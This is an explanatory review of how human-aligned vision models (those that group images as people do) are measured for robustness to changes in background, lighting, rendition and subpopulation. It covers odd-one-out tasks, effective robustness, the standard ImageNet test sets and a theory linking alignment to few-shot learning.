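# Robustness of human-aligned vision models when background, lighting and other conditions change

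## Human-aligned representations and changes in viewing conditions

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and produces a label such as "dog", a caption, or a numerical description that other software can use. A human-aligned vision model groups images much as people do, so two pictures that most people would call alike are also represented as similar in the model. Some models reach this agreement because researchers trained them on human judgements, while others reach it without such training and researchers identify them by testing. "Aligned" here refers only to agreement about similarity, not to a model's values or intentions.

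People can recognise a mug at dusk, on an unfamiliar table, from behind or in a blurred photograph, but vision models often fail under changes like these. A model that groups images as people do may also handle such changes as people do. Testing this requires measuring both the model's agreement with people and its stability when conditions change.

### From an image to a representation

A vision model transforms an image's pixel values layer by layer into a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, called the image's representation. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, describe it as a point in a high-dimensional space, where two sheep lie close together and a sheep and a cake lie far apart. Researchers usually take the representation from one of the last layers. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network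 Representations*, found that earlier layers matched people's judgements of objects less well.

Two formulas for closeness recur in this field. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results:

x · y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₚyₚ

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two representations by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and each have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling the first to (6, 8) doubles both the dot product, to 48, and that representation's length, to 10, so the cosine similarity stays at 0.96. If brighter light only lengthened a representation, it would not change the cosine similarity, but real networks may not respond to light so simply.

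In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) found that a standard image classifier represented lizards similarly to some plants and fruits because of similar texture, colour or background. After they retrained the model on human-like similarity judgements, a procedure they call AligNet, its representations of lizards were closer to those of other animals.

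If the leaves behind a lizard help determine its position in the model's representation, a photograph of the same lizard on sand should have a different position, and any answer that depends on the position may change too. Retraining that moves lizards towards the other animals might reduce the influence of the leaves. It might also only shift every lizard towards the animals, without narrowing the gap between the lizard on leaves and the lizard on sand. The example cannot show which of these happens, because texture, colour and background are all possible causes and are not varied separately.

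### The odd-one-out task

Psychologists often use the odd-one-out task to find out how people group images. A participant sees three images, called a triplet, and picks the one least like the other two, which identifies those two as the most similar pair. Participants do not rate similarity numerically, so it does not matter that people use rating scales differently.

Researchers can apply the same test to a model by computing its similarity for each of the three pairs of images and counting the image outside the most similar pair as the model's answer. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which this answer matches the human one, and random guessing gives 33.3%.

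The highest similarity alone hides how close the decision was. A function called the softmax keeps that information by turning the three similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. For a triplet of cat, dog and candelabra, with s for similarity,

P(cat and dog are the closest pair) = exp(s_cat,dog / τ) / [exp(s_cat,dog / τ) + exp(s_cat,candelabra / τ) + exp(s_dog,candelabra / τ)]

The number τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the probabilities favour the largest similarity. With invented similarities the calculation runs as follows.

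| Closest pair | Odd one out | Similarity s | exp(s) | Probability, τ = 1 | Probability, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | candelabra | 0.80 | 2.23 | 0.49 | 0.997 |
| cat, candelabra | dog | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.27 | 0.002 |
| dog, candelabra | cat | 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.24 | 0.001 |

The candelabra is the answer at either temperature. Other triplets have no clear answer even for people, and Muttenthaler and colleagues give knife, table and candelabra as an example. Similarities of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.30 would yield nearly equal probabilities of about 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 at τ = 1.

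A change of background can make a model lose its original judgement. Suppose the dog is photographed in a candlelit dining room, while the other two photographs stay the same. If the similarity of dog and candelabra rises from 0.10 to 0.60, and that of dog and cat falls from 0.80 to 0.55, the model's odd one out becomes the cat. Most people would presumably still pick the candelabra. Lampinen and Greff show this type of error in a real triplet of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, while most vision models pick the cat, following background colour and texture.

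### The THINGS judgements and their noise ceiling

Most of the human data in this field comes from THINGS, a database of everyday objects and photographs. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements on 1,854 objects, collected online from 12,340 people. The judgements cover less than 0.5% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, but every pair of objects appeared at least once, and about eight times on average, each time with a third object as context.

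Each object appears in the THINGS similarity judgements as a single photograph. The data show that people judge a cat more similar to a dog than to a candelabra, but they contain no direct evidence on whether people would judge a cat in shadow similar to the same cat in sunlight. A model fitted to these judgements can therefore learn that kind of stability only indirectly.

People also disagree with one another, which limits the score that any model can reach. Hebart and colleagues measured this limit, called the noise ceiling, by giving the same 1,000 triplets to many participants and averaging the share who chose the most common answer to each triplet. Published estimates for THINGS run from 66.7% to 68.9%, and this text uses 67%. A model that scores 60% is roughly four fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

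When participants saw the same triplet twice, they gave the same answer 86% of the time. This figure is an upper bound, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later and some participants may have remembered their first answer. Even so, much of the disagreement between participants seems to reflect lasting differences rather than careless clicking. A "human-aligned" model is aligned with the pooled answers of many people, and any one of them may group things differently.

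### Comparing whole similarity matrices

Representational similarity analysis compares a model with people on all pairs of images at once, rather than one triplet at a time. Researchers record the similarity of every pair in a square table called a similarity matrix, with one matrix for people and one for the model. For 1,854 objects, each matrix holds about 1.7 million distinct pairs. The human similarities can come from a statistical model fitted to odd-one-out choices, or from a task in which people arrange images on a screen so that similar ones are close together.

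The two matrices can be compared even though the individual numbers in the model's representation have no counterparts in a person. *Representational geometry*, a paper on comparing brain regions with one another and with computational models, says the attraction of the method is that it removes the need to match individual units across two systems.

The usual score is the Spearman rank correlation. It asks only whether the two matrices put the pairs in the same order, with 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation. Suppose there are four images, of a cat, a dog, a lizard and a fern. People rank the six pairs, from most to least similar, as cat–dog, cat–lizard, dog–lizard, lizard–fern, cat–fern, dog–fern. A model that follows leafy backgrounds moves lizard–fern up to second place and keeps the rest in order. Two pairs have then slipped by one rank and one pair has climbed by two, so the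 squared differences add up to 6, and the correlation is

1 − (6 × 6) / (6 × 35) = 0.83

The model scores well although it puts the lizard closer to the fern than to the cat. A model can have a high correlation over a whole matrix and still make the kind of error that matters when backgrounds change.

Networks that are better at labelling images do not necessarily agree more with people. Across the networks that Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues tested, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had almost no correlation with odd-one-out accuracy (r = 0.099). Networks can also agree with people without being trained on human similarity judgements. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into a handful of very broad classes. With as few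 as eight classes, the networks matched the THINGS judgements better than every other model in the comparison, including large and widely used ones. The class labels in the main experiments came from splitting up the representations of an already trained network, but hand-made broad categories gave similar results.

How closely a model matches human judgements also depends on the kind of similarity people judge. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports that DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, ranked first on colour similarity but near the middle on similarity of meaning. CLIP, trained on images paired with text, ranked first on meaning but did not stand out on colour.

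### Linear probes and distillation

To test whether a representation supports recognition, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on top of a frozen model. Given a representation x, the probe scores each class c as w_c · x + b_c, where the weights w_c and constant b_c are learned, and picks the class with the highest score. (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues use "linear probing" to mean a learned linear transformation that brings a representation closer to human similarity judgements.) A probe can give little weight to the numbers in x that track the background, whereas plain cosine similarity uses every number without reweighting. A model may therefore still label a lizard correctly on sand while its similarity judgements about that lizard change, so stable labels are weak evidence that the model groups images stably.

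Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or the similarity structure of another, the teacher. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes its common use, which is to make a small network behave like a large one that needs more computation. Distillation can also help when human data are scarce. Researchers first adjust a strong teacher to fit the human judgements they have, then use it to label millions of new triplets, and finally train the student until its softmax probabilities match the teacher's. Because the teacher is usually already a capable model, any gain in the student's robustness may come from the human judgements or from something the teacher had learned before it was adjusted to fit them.

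### Four kinds of change

"Robustness" covers several abilities, which researchers test with different images. One is handling nuisance changes, in which some feature of the scene varies but the correct answer stays the same. In *CNS-Bench*, for example, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to vary snow from a light fall to enough to cover objects completely. Changes in background, viewpoint, image quality and lighting are also nuisance changes. Training on images with artificially varied lighting helps, but according to *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (2026), models trained this way are still less robust than humans.

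In a subpopulation shift, a model is tested on different subtypes of the classes it learned in training. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) tests, for example, whether a model that learned "dog" from poodles and terriers can recognize a Dalmatian as a dog. The shift barely affected human participants, but most models lost a large part of their accuracy. However, the benchmark uses ordinary photographs and does not deliberately vary the lighting or setting.

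A change of rendition replaces the photograph with another kind of picture, such as a sketch. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) gathered 30,000 images of objects from ImageNet classes, including paintings, embroideries, toys and drawings. Such pictures mostly preserve an object's shape but often lose its natural texture.

Researchers also build test sets by keeping only the images on which a model fails. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) built one from downloaded photographs of familiar objects by deleting those that a fixed classifier labelled correctly, which left 7,500 that it got wrong. An image can enter such a set because of an odd background, clutter or an unusual pose. A better score on the set therefore shows that a model avoids some of the old classifier's mistakes, but it doesn't show which feature of the images the model handles better.

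Success on one of these tests may not carry over to another. Hendrycks and colleagues found that heavily distorting the training images helped models recognise artistic renditions. Similar methods helped little when shopfront photographs came from France instead of North America, and error rates roughly doubled with every method. No method in their study helped consistently. Dünkel and colleagues compared more than 40 classifiers and found that the ranking changed with the type of shift, and even with the strength of a single shift. The best-known claim that alignment brings robustness may therefore not extend to changes in background or lighting, since the AligNet robustness tests used subpopulation shifts and images selected because models failed on them, neither of which varies background or lighting by itself.

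### Three positions

Existing results support three readings of how human alignment and robustness are related. The first is that human-like grouping itself makes a model more robust, because a model that organises images by what they show depends less on incidental features. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues take this view, and *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) argues for a version of it in learning from very few examples. The second is that the gains come from strong teacher models, broad training data and scale, and would largely appear without any human judgements. The third is that alignment and robustness are separate properties, and one can improve while the other stays the same or gets worse.

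## How robustness to changed conditions is measured

Choosing between the three positions requires a score that separates stability under changed conditions from general recognition skill. A model that labels ordinary photographs more accurately usually labels dark or snowy ones more accurately too, even if it is no less sensitive to darkness or snow. Researchers use several scores, which can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

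### Accuracy drop and corruption error

The simplest score is the drop in accuracy:

drop = accuracy on ordinary images − accuracy on shifted images

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) describes two hypothetical models. On shifted images, the first model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and the second's from 90% to 76%. The second labels slightly more of the shifted images correctly, but Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust because its accuracy drops by 5 points rather than 14.

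For damaged images the usual score is corruption error, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced together with the test set ImageNet-C. They applied 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, fog and changed brightness, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths each. Some kinds of damage hide more than others, so they divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early image classifier. With E₁ to E₅ for the error rates at the five strengths of one kind of damage,

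corruption error = (E₁ + … + E₅ for the model) / (E₁ + … + E₅ for AlexNet)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 kinds of image damage, and lower is better. A relative version first subtracts each network's error rate on undamaged images from its error rate on damaged ones, which leaves only the errors that the damage added.

Suppose AlexNet errs on 44% of clean images and on 50, 58, 66, 74 and 82% of images at five levels of increasingly thick fog, while a newer network errs on 24% of clean images and on 30, 38, 46, 54 and 63% in fog. The newer network's corruption error is 231/330, or 70%. Its relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's clean error at every fog level, is (231 − 120)/(330 − 220), or 101%. Fog added about as many errors to the new network as to the old one, so the whole improvement came from better recognition of clear photographs. Hendrycks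 and Dietterich found much the same in real networks. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, a widely used later classifier, the mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but relative corruption error hardly changed and if anything got worse.

### Worst groups and paired images

An average can hide a group of images on which a model fails. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on whichever group it handles worst:

worst-group accuracy = the minimum of accuracy(g) over all groups g

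Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group of images where it does worst. Suppose a test set has 900 photographs of lizards on leaves and 100 of lizards on sand. A model that labels 95% of the first group and 40% of the second correctly has an average accuracy of 89.5%. Another that labels 90% and 80% correctly averages 89.0%. The first model's average accuracy is half a point higher, but the second's worst-group accuracy is 40 points higher. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists textures and backgrounds among the features that can keep average accuracy high while accuracy on some subgroup is very low. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires sorting the images into the relevant groups beforehand.

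Prediction consistency compares a model's answers to two images of the same object:

consistency = pairs with the same answer / all pairs

Suppose a model is tested on 100 mugs, each photographed once in daylight and once at dusk. It labels 65 correctly in both photographs, 15 only in daylight, 15 only at dusk and 5 in neither. Its accuracy is 80% under both conditions, so the accuracy drop is zero, yet its answer changes for at least 30 mugs. Accuracy must still be measured alongside consistency, because a model that labels every mug a bowl is perfectly consistent but always wrong.

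Hendrycks and Dietterich count how often a model's answer changes along short sequences in which an image gradually brightens, tilts or moves. Their flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs that receive different labels. If a model labels five frames "mug, mug, cup, mug, mug", two of the four pairs differ and the flip probability is 0.5. Taori and colleagues score video more harshly, by taking the model's worst answer within a stretch of about 20 similar frames.

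Researchers could apply the same count to the odd-one-out task by relighting one photograph in each triplet and recording how often the model's choice stays the same. This would directly measure how stable the model's groupings are, whereas all the scores above measure how stable its labels are.

A paired comparison can also go wrong if the editing itself confuses the model. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, therefore add a control. They studied vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They digitally erased an object, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked whether the object was there. For the control they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image. The difference between the two error rates is the model's reliance on the surrounding scene:

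reliance = error when the scene misleads − error under the control

Mohammad and Younis predict a model's error in a target setting as ordinary error + reliance × d, where d is the share of questions that mislead. A model with 10% ordinary error and a reliance of 40 points has a lower predicted error than one with 16% and 10 points only while d is below 0.2. At d = 0.5, the predicted errors are 30% and 21%. In tests they registered in advance, choosing models by this sum instead of by ordinary error cut the chosen model's error from 30.4% to 18.8% on two image collections but did not help on a third. A model's rank can therefore depend on how often the scene misleads, which a single robustness score does not account for.

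### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is the difference between a model's accuracy on shifted images and the accuracy that its ordinary performance would predict. The prediction comes from a line fitted to many reference models, usually classifiers trained on ImageNet alone. Accuracy cannot pass 0 or 100%, so a straight line could hold only over part of the range. Researchers therefore first convert each accuracy a with the logit function, which stretches the two ends of the scale:

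logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

logit(predicted shifted accuracy) = w × logit(ordinary accuracy) + b

effective robustness = actual shifted accuracy − predicted shifted accuracy

The fit gives the slope w and the constant b. In a hypothetical fit with w = 1 and b = −ln 2, the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. A model with 80% accuracy on ordinary images has odds of 4 to 1, so the line predicts odds of 2 to 1, or 66.7% accuracy, on shifted images.

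| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Drop | Predicted shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 42.9% | +7.1 points |
| B | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 66.7% | +3.3 points |
| C | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 81.8% | −1.8 points |

All three models lose 10 points of accuracy, which doubles model C's errors but increases model A's by only a quarter. Compared with typical models of the same ordinary accuracy, model A does better under the changed conditions and model C does slightly worse.

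High effective robustness does not make model A the best choice, because the model labels only half the shifted images correctly. Taori and colleagues add a second measure, relative robustness, which is a modified model's accuracy on shifted images minus the original model's accuracy on the same images. Effective and relative robustness can have opposite signs. Adversarial training, which exposes a model to images with tiny pixel changes designed to mislead it, gave networks an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. Their average relative robustness there was −8.5 points, meaning that the training had made them less accurate on those frames.

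Muttenthaler and colleagues reported the gains of their AligNet models on ImageNet-A and BREEDS as differences in accuracy from the base models, which corresponds to relative robustness. Testing whether these gains exceed what better general recognition would bring also requires each model's ordinary accuracy and a line fitted to comparable models.

### Accuracy on the line and its exceptions

Effective robustness is informative only if ordinary and shifted accuracy are closely related across models. Around 2020 this relation looked very regular. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. For standard models, ordinary accuracy almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of similar photographs. When the shift came from real photographs, most methods meant to increase robustness did not raise shifted accuracy above the level predicted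 from ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness on artificially damaged images was also only weakly related to effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (r = 0.24).

The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. This raised the effective robustness of the more accurate models by at most about two points, and one network trained on 300 times as much data showed no gain. The amount of data alone does not seem to be the cause. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that changing the size of a training set without changing its source leaves effective robustness unchanged.

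In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) named the pattern and, using more than 3,000 trained models, also found it in satellite images, wildlife photographs and other data. On ImageNet-V2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. Simple methods such as nearest-neighbour classification followed the same lines as deep networks. One exception was tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, on which models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95%.

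Later work found that the line often fails when models depend on spurious correlations, meaning features that go with the right answer in the training images without determining it, such as a leafy background that usually accompanies lizards. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) shows that the relation between accuracies on different subpopulations can then bend into a moon shape. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong training labels combined with nuisance features can reverse the relation, so that models with better ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted images. The choice of test sets may also partly explain the line's regularity. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, worked out the conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features and found that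 most leading test sets do not meet them.

Models with better ordinary accuracy can do better on a shifted test set as a whole but worse on a large part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of models and searched shifted test sets for images on which this reversal occurred. Across all photographs from one wildlife camera, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.89. On a subset of up to 1,000 photographs, about 16% of the total, it was −0.77. Images in the subset tended to be infrared shots or show partly hidden bobcats, while the rest tended to show centred bobcats in daylight. The subset with a negative correlation covered about three quarters of the images in a chest X-ray collection, but only 6% in a set of drawings.

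A search for negative correlations could find some by chance, so the researchers tested the subsets on models not used in the search. Randomly chosen subsets kept their positive correlation. For human-aligned models, an effective robustness near zero on a whole test set could therefore hide a real gain or loss on the images where background or lighting is misleading.

The line also depends on which images count as ordinary. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ImageNet classifiers with CLIP-type models trained on captioned photographs from the YFCC collection. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test set, but the ImageNet models did when the ordinary test set came from YFCC. A model looks robust when the ordinary images are unlike those it was trained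 on, because its low score on them lowers the score predicted for the changed images.

Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from two ordinary test sets at once, one for each source of training data:

logit(predicted shifted accuracy) = w₁ × logit(accuracy on set 1) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on set 2) + b

After the correction, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero for models trained on LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, and from 2.59 to 0.77 for the YFCC models. A model trained on web images may still recognise sketches far better than an ImageNet classifier, but the correction implies that its accuracy on web images already predicts this. The correction requires knowing what each model was trained on, which rules out many models with private training data.

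Researchers still report effective robustness, but later findings support reporting it with ordinary accuracy, worst-group accuracy and results on paired images. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that methods for predicting shifted accuracy without labels fail where spurious features are strong, so these estimates cannot replace measured results in those cases.

### What the standard test sets contain

Six test sets, or families of test sets, appear often in this field. All six use ImageNet's classes or groups of those classes, so researchers can test an ImageNet classifier on them with little adjustment.

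| Test set | Images | Classes | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 new photographs | 1,000 | small, unplanned differences in collection |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 photographs | 200 | mixed, selected through one classifier's errors |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 artworks, toys and other renditions | 200 | rendition |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 black-and-white sketches | 1,000 | rendition, with little colour or texture |
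| ImageNet-C | ImageNet test photographs in 75 damaged versions | 1,000 | image quality, weather, brightness and contrast |
| BREEDS | ImageNet photographs, regrouped | 13 to 30 broad classes | subpopulation shift |

ImageNet-V2 came from an attempt to repeat the original collection of ImageNet's test photographs. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* reports that the crowdsourcing process changed slightly and that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on the new images. People label both sets about equally well, as Taori and colleagues note, so the new photographs are not simply harder to recognise. Because nobody varied a particular feature of the scenes, a gain on ImageNet-V2 cannot be attributed to better handling of any specific condition, such as lighting or background.

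A ResNet-50 classifier selected the photographs for ImageNet-A. ImageNet-R, collected by Hendrycks and colleagues, contains renditions such as cartoons, origami and video game graphics, according to *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026). ImageNet-Sketch uses images from a web search to test whether a model can classify images without colour and texture. Most sketches presumably lack a background too, so a good score is not evidence that a model can ignore a misleading background.

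ImageNet-C is the only one of the six to vary brightness and contrast in controlled steps. But it alters finished photographs, so the shadows and the direction of the light stay the same. Tests with rendered scenes and ObjectNet, a set of objects photographed in unusual positions, come closer to testing such changes.

To build BREEDS, Santurkar and colleagues grouped ImageNet's classes into broader ones by visual similarity. This meant rearranging WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings that ImageNet uses, which puts umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings". They then split the subtypes of each broad class at random between training and test. The four tasks are Entity-13, Entity-30, Living-17 and Non-living-26, each named after its number of broad classes. All photographs come from the same collection, which rules out differences in how researchers gathered the training and test images.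 Standard models lost more than 30% of their accuracy in most cases.

### Where the measurements mislead

Whether a test image is unfamiliar depends on what the model has already seen. ImageNet-C was a fair test for networks trained on clean ImageNet photographs, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found images with the same kinds of blur, noise, weather and compression in the web collection LAION. They designed six stranger distortions, including mosaics of small pictures and checkerboards of light and dark squares. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, the resulting test set is about 70 units from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

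The same study also measured how much training on a distortion improves accuracy on it. In a test with 16 broad classes, a large model pretrained on LAION labelled 99.8% of undistorted images correctly, but averaged only about 57% across the six new distortions. After training on other images with the same distortions, it reached about 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted images fell slightly, to 99.2%. Training on a type of change can thus add about 30 percentage points without improving ordinary recognition. When a human-aligned model and its base model share the same pretraining, both have the same advantage, so comparing them is safer than comparing models from different families. Any images added during alignment could still make the comparison unfair.

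Li and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C is close to saturation. Across the 58 models they tested, average accuracy stayed near or above 60% and fell little as the image damage got stronger. This average is well below 100%, but it includes small and old networks, and the better models have become hard to tell apart. They also report saturating scores on other test sets of the ImageNet era, while the models still differ widely on their own distortions. On those distortions, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 people tested in a laboratory, so human accuracy is no longer the upper limit. The older sets are still in general use, and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) includes ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A in its evaluation.

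ImageNet-A has a different weakness because its images were selected using a single classifier. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images score close to chance (0.5%) on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional point on ordinary images brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so a large gain on ImageNet-A may reflect only a small improvement in general recognition. A graph of the two accuracies therefore bends sharply at ResNet-50, and a single fitted line would give misleading values of effective robustness. Shi and colleagues left ImageNet-A out of their analysis for this reason.

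If 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and a model that scores higher must be reproducing some of the mistakes. Mohammad and Younis had an AI model from outside their comparison check the questions on which at least 27 of 30 models disagreed with the label, and they dropped 835 items. This check misses wrong labels that most of the models agree with, which can occur when a misleading background leads the labeller and the models to the same wrong answer.

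Real photographs also tend to change in several ways at once. In the wildlife data that Miller and colleagues used, a new camera brings a new angle, new lighting and a new background. A model that does well at new locations is useful to a biologist, but its score cannot show which of the three changes it handles better. Santurkar and colleagues warn that artificial changes and newly collected images can both introduce unintended differences, so they built BREEDS from existing photographs.

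Finally, a score depends on how researchers get an answer from the model. In zero-shot use, a CLIP-type model receives no labelled examples and picks the class whose written description, or prompt, is closest to the image in the model's representation. Results vary with the wording of the prompt. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) combines 80 handwritten prompts on the ImageNet test sets. A linear probe learns from labelled images and can pick up its own spurious features from them. The AligNet results on ImageNet-A and BREEDS come from linear probes.

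Santurkar and colleagues recovered part of the lost accuracy by retraining only the last layer of their networks on the new subtypes, which amounts to fitting a new linear probe. Some of the failure therefore came from the final classifier and the rest from the representation. A probe may score higher on BREEDS with an aligned representation because that representation is more stable, or because it makes the features that all dogs share easier to find. Measuring the distances between images directly, without a trained classifier, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

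## The case that human-like grouping brings robustness

*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, by Sucholutsky and Griffiths at Princeton, gives the most developed argument that human-like grouping brings robustness. They treat learning as communication between a teacher, representing people, and a student, representing the model. A student that organises images as the teacher does interprets the teacher's hints correctly and needs fewer of them. They illustrate a mismatch with a modern chemist demonstrating a reaction to a sixteenth-century alchemist. Both know the materials, but the alchemist sorts substances so differently that he learns very little from the demonstration.

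### Learning through a noisy channel

In the formal version, teacher and student both know a set of objects, but only the teacher sees a new one. The teacher describes it by answering questions such as "is it closer to the cat than to the fern?" Each answer carries one bit of information and lets the student rule out the part of its own representation space where the answer would be false. Sucholutsky and Griffiths explain in *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?* that an ordinary label such as "tiger" amounts to a set of such comparisons: closer to tigers than to zebras, closer to tigers than to horses, and so on.

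Misalignment is the share of comparisons on which the two disagree. For n objects there are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 comparisons, so

e = comparisons answered differently / [n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2]

The earlier example of the cat, dog, lizard and fern gives 12 comparisons. The model that relied on leafy backgrounds differs from people on two of them, because it puts the lizard closer to the fern than to either the cat or the dog. Its misalignment is 2/12, or about 0.17.

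When the two disagree, the student misreads some of the answers. Sucholutsky and Griffiths model this as a noisy channel, a line that flips each transmitted bit with probability e. Information theory gives the capacity of such a line, meaning the useful information that each bit can carry:

capacity = 1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

A student with misalignment e therefore needs about 1/(1 − H(e)) times as many comparisons as a perfectly aligned one. If the aligned student needs 100, the others need the following.

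| Misalignment e | H(e) | Capacity | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 188 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 842 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 188 |

The cost rises steeply. The leaf-following model, at e = 0.17, already needs about 286 comparisons, although its rank correlation with people was 0.83.

The last row leads to the theory's surprising result that ease of learning is U-shaped, higher at very high and very low alignment than in the middle. At e = 0.5, the answers that reach the student are no better than coin tosses. At e = 0.9, nearly all of them are wrong, but a student with this information can reverse every answer, leaving only 10% errors.

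A model's disagreements with people are systematic, but the formula treats them as random, like the errors on a noisy telephone line, which a speaker can overcome by repeating the message. Both errors of the leaf-following model involve the lizard, and it will misread the comparison of lizard, cat and fern in the same way however often the teacher repeats it. Extra comparisons help only if they involve objects that the student places correctly. The formula also gives the minimum number of comparisons needed, and a real learner may need many more.

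### From few examples to changed conditions

The theorem is about few-shot learning, in which a model learns a new class from a handful of examples, so it doesn't directly cover recognizing a familiar class in unfamiliar lighting. Sucholutsky and Griffiths connect the two by treating recognition under a shift as learning with no examples from the new conditions, a framing they concede is "less intuitive".

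Their appendix gives a preliminary analysis in which each class has a centre in the representation space and a shift moves that centre. A model's sensitivity to the shift is the share of comparisons that flip as a result. They state without proof that sensitivity follows the same U-shaped logic as few-shot learning, provided the shift flips none of the teacher's own comparisons. The inequality as printed makes models of medium alignment the least sensitive, presumably by mistake, since the surrounding text claims the opposite.

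A larger difficulty is that the theory assumes the student gets comparisons involving the new object wrong at the same rate, e, as comparisons among the objects it already knows. Suppose a model agrees with people on 95% of comparisons among daylight photographs, and the new photograph shows a lizard at dusk. The argument gives the model an advantage only if it still agrees on about 95% of comparisons that involve the dusk photograph. Robustness tests are meant to check whether it does. The theory explains why continued agreement would be useful, but gives no reason to expect it when conditions change.

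The appendix has a separate theorem for adversarial examples, which are images chosen to mislead a model. It defines such an image as the one on which teacher and student disagree most, and implies that a better aligned student will on average disagree less even there. The predicted relationship is not U-shaped, so the least aligned models should do worst. The proof assumes that the comparisons are independent, each with probability e of an error. That assumption is generous here, because someone who designs a misleading image looks for cases where many errors occur together.

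### The test on 491 models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths then examined 491 classifiers from a public software library, all of which sort photographs into the ImageNet classes. The human data were more than 425,000 similarity judgements by about 1,200 people on six sets of images. According to *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023), which uses three of these sets, each set has 120 images and 71,400 judgements, which works out at ten per pair of images.

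Unlike the THINGS judgements, which are odd-one-out choices, these data are similarity scores for pairs. At least three of the sets each cover only one category (animals, fruits or vegetables). To score well on the animal set, a model must order animals relative to one another as people do, but the set doesn't test whether the model confuses animals with other things, such as lizards with leaves.

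The study scored each model's alignment in three ways and averaged each score over the six sets. The first score is the share of triplet comparisons on which the model and people agree, which is the quantity in the theorem. The second is the Spearman correlation, which ranked the models in almost the same order as the triplet score (correlation 0.992). The third is the Pearson correlation, which depends on the sizes of the similarities as well as their order.

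The few-shot learning results resembled the prediction. The most and least human-aligned models tended to learn new classes from few examples better than models in the middle. This U-shaped relation accounted for about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from a single example per class.

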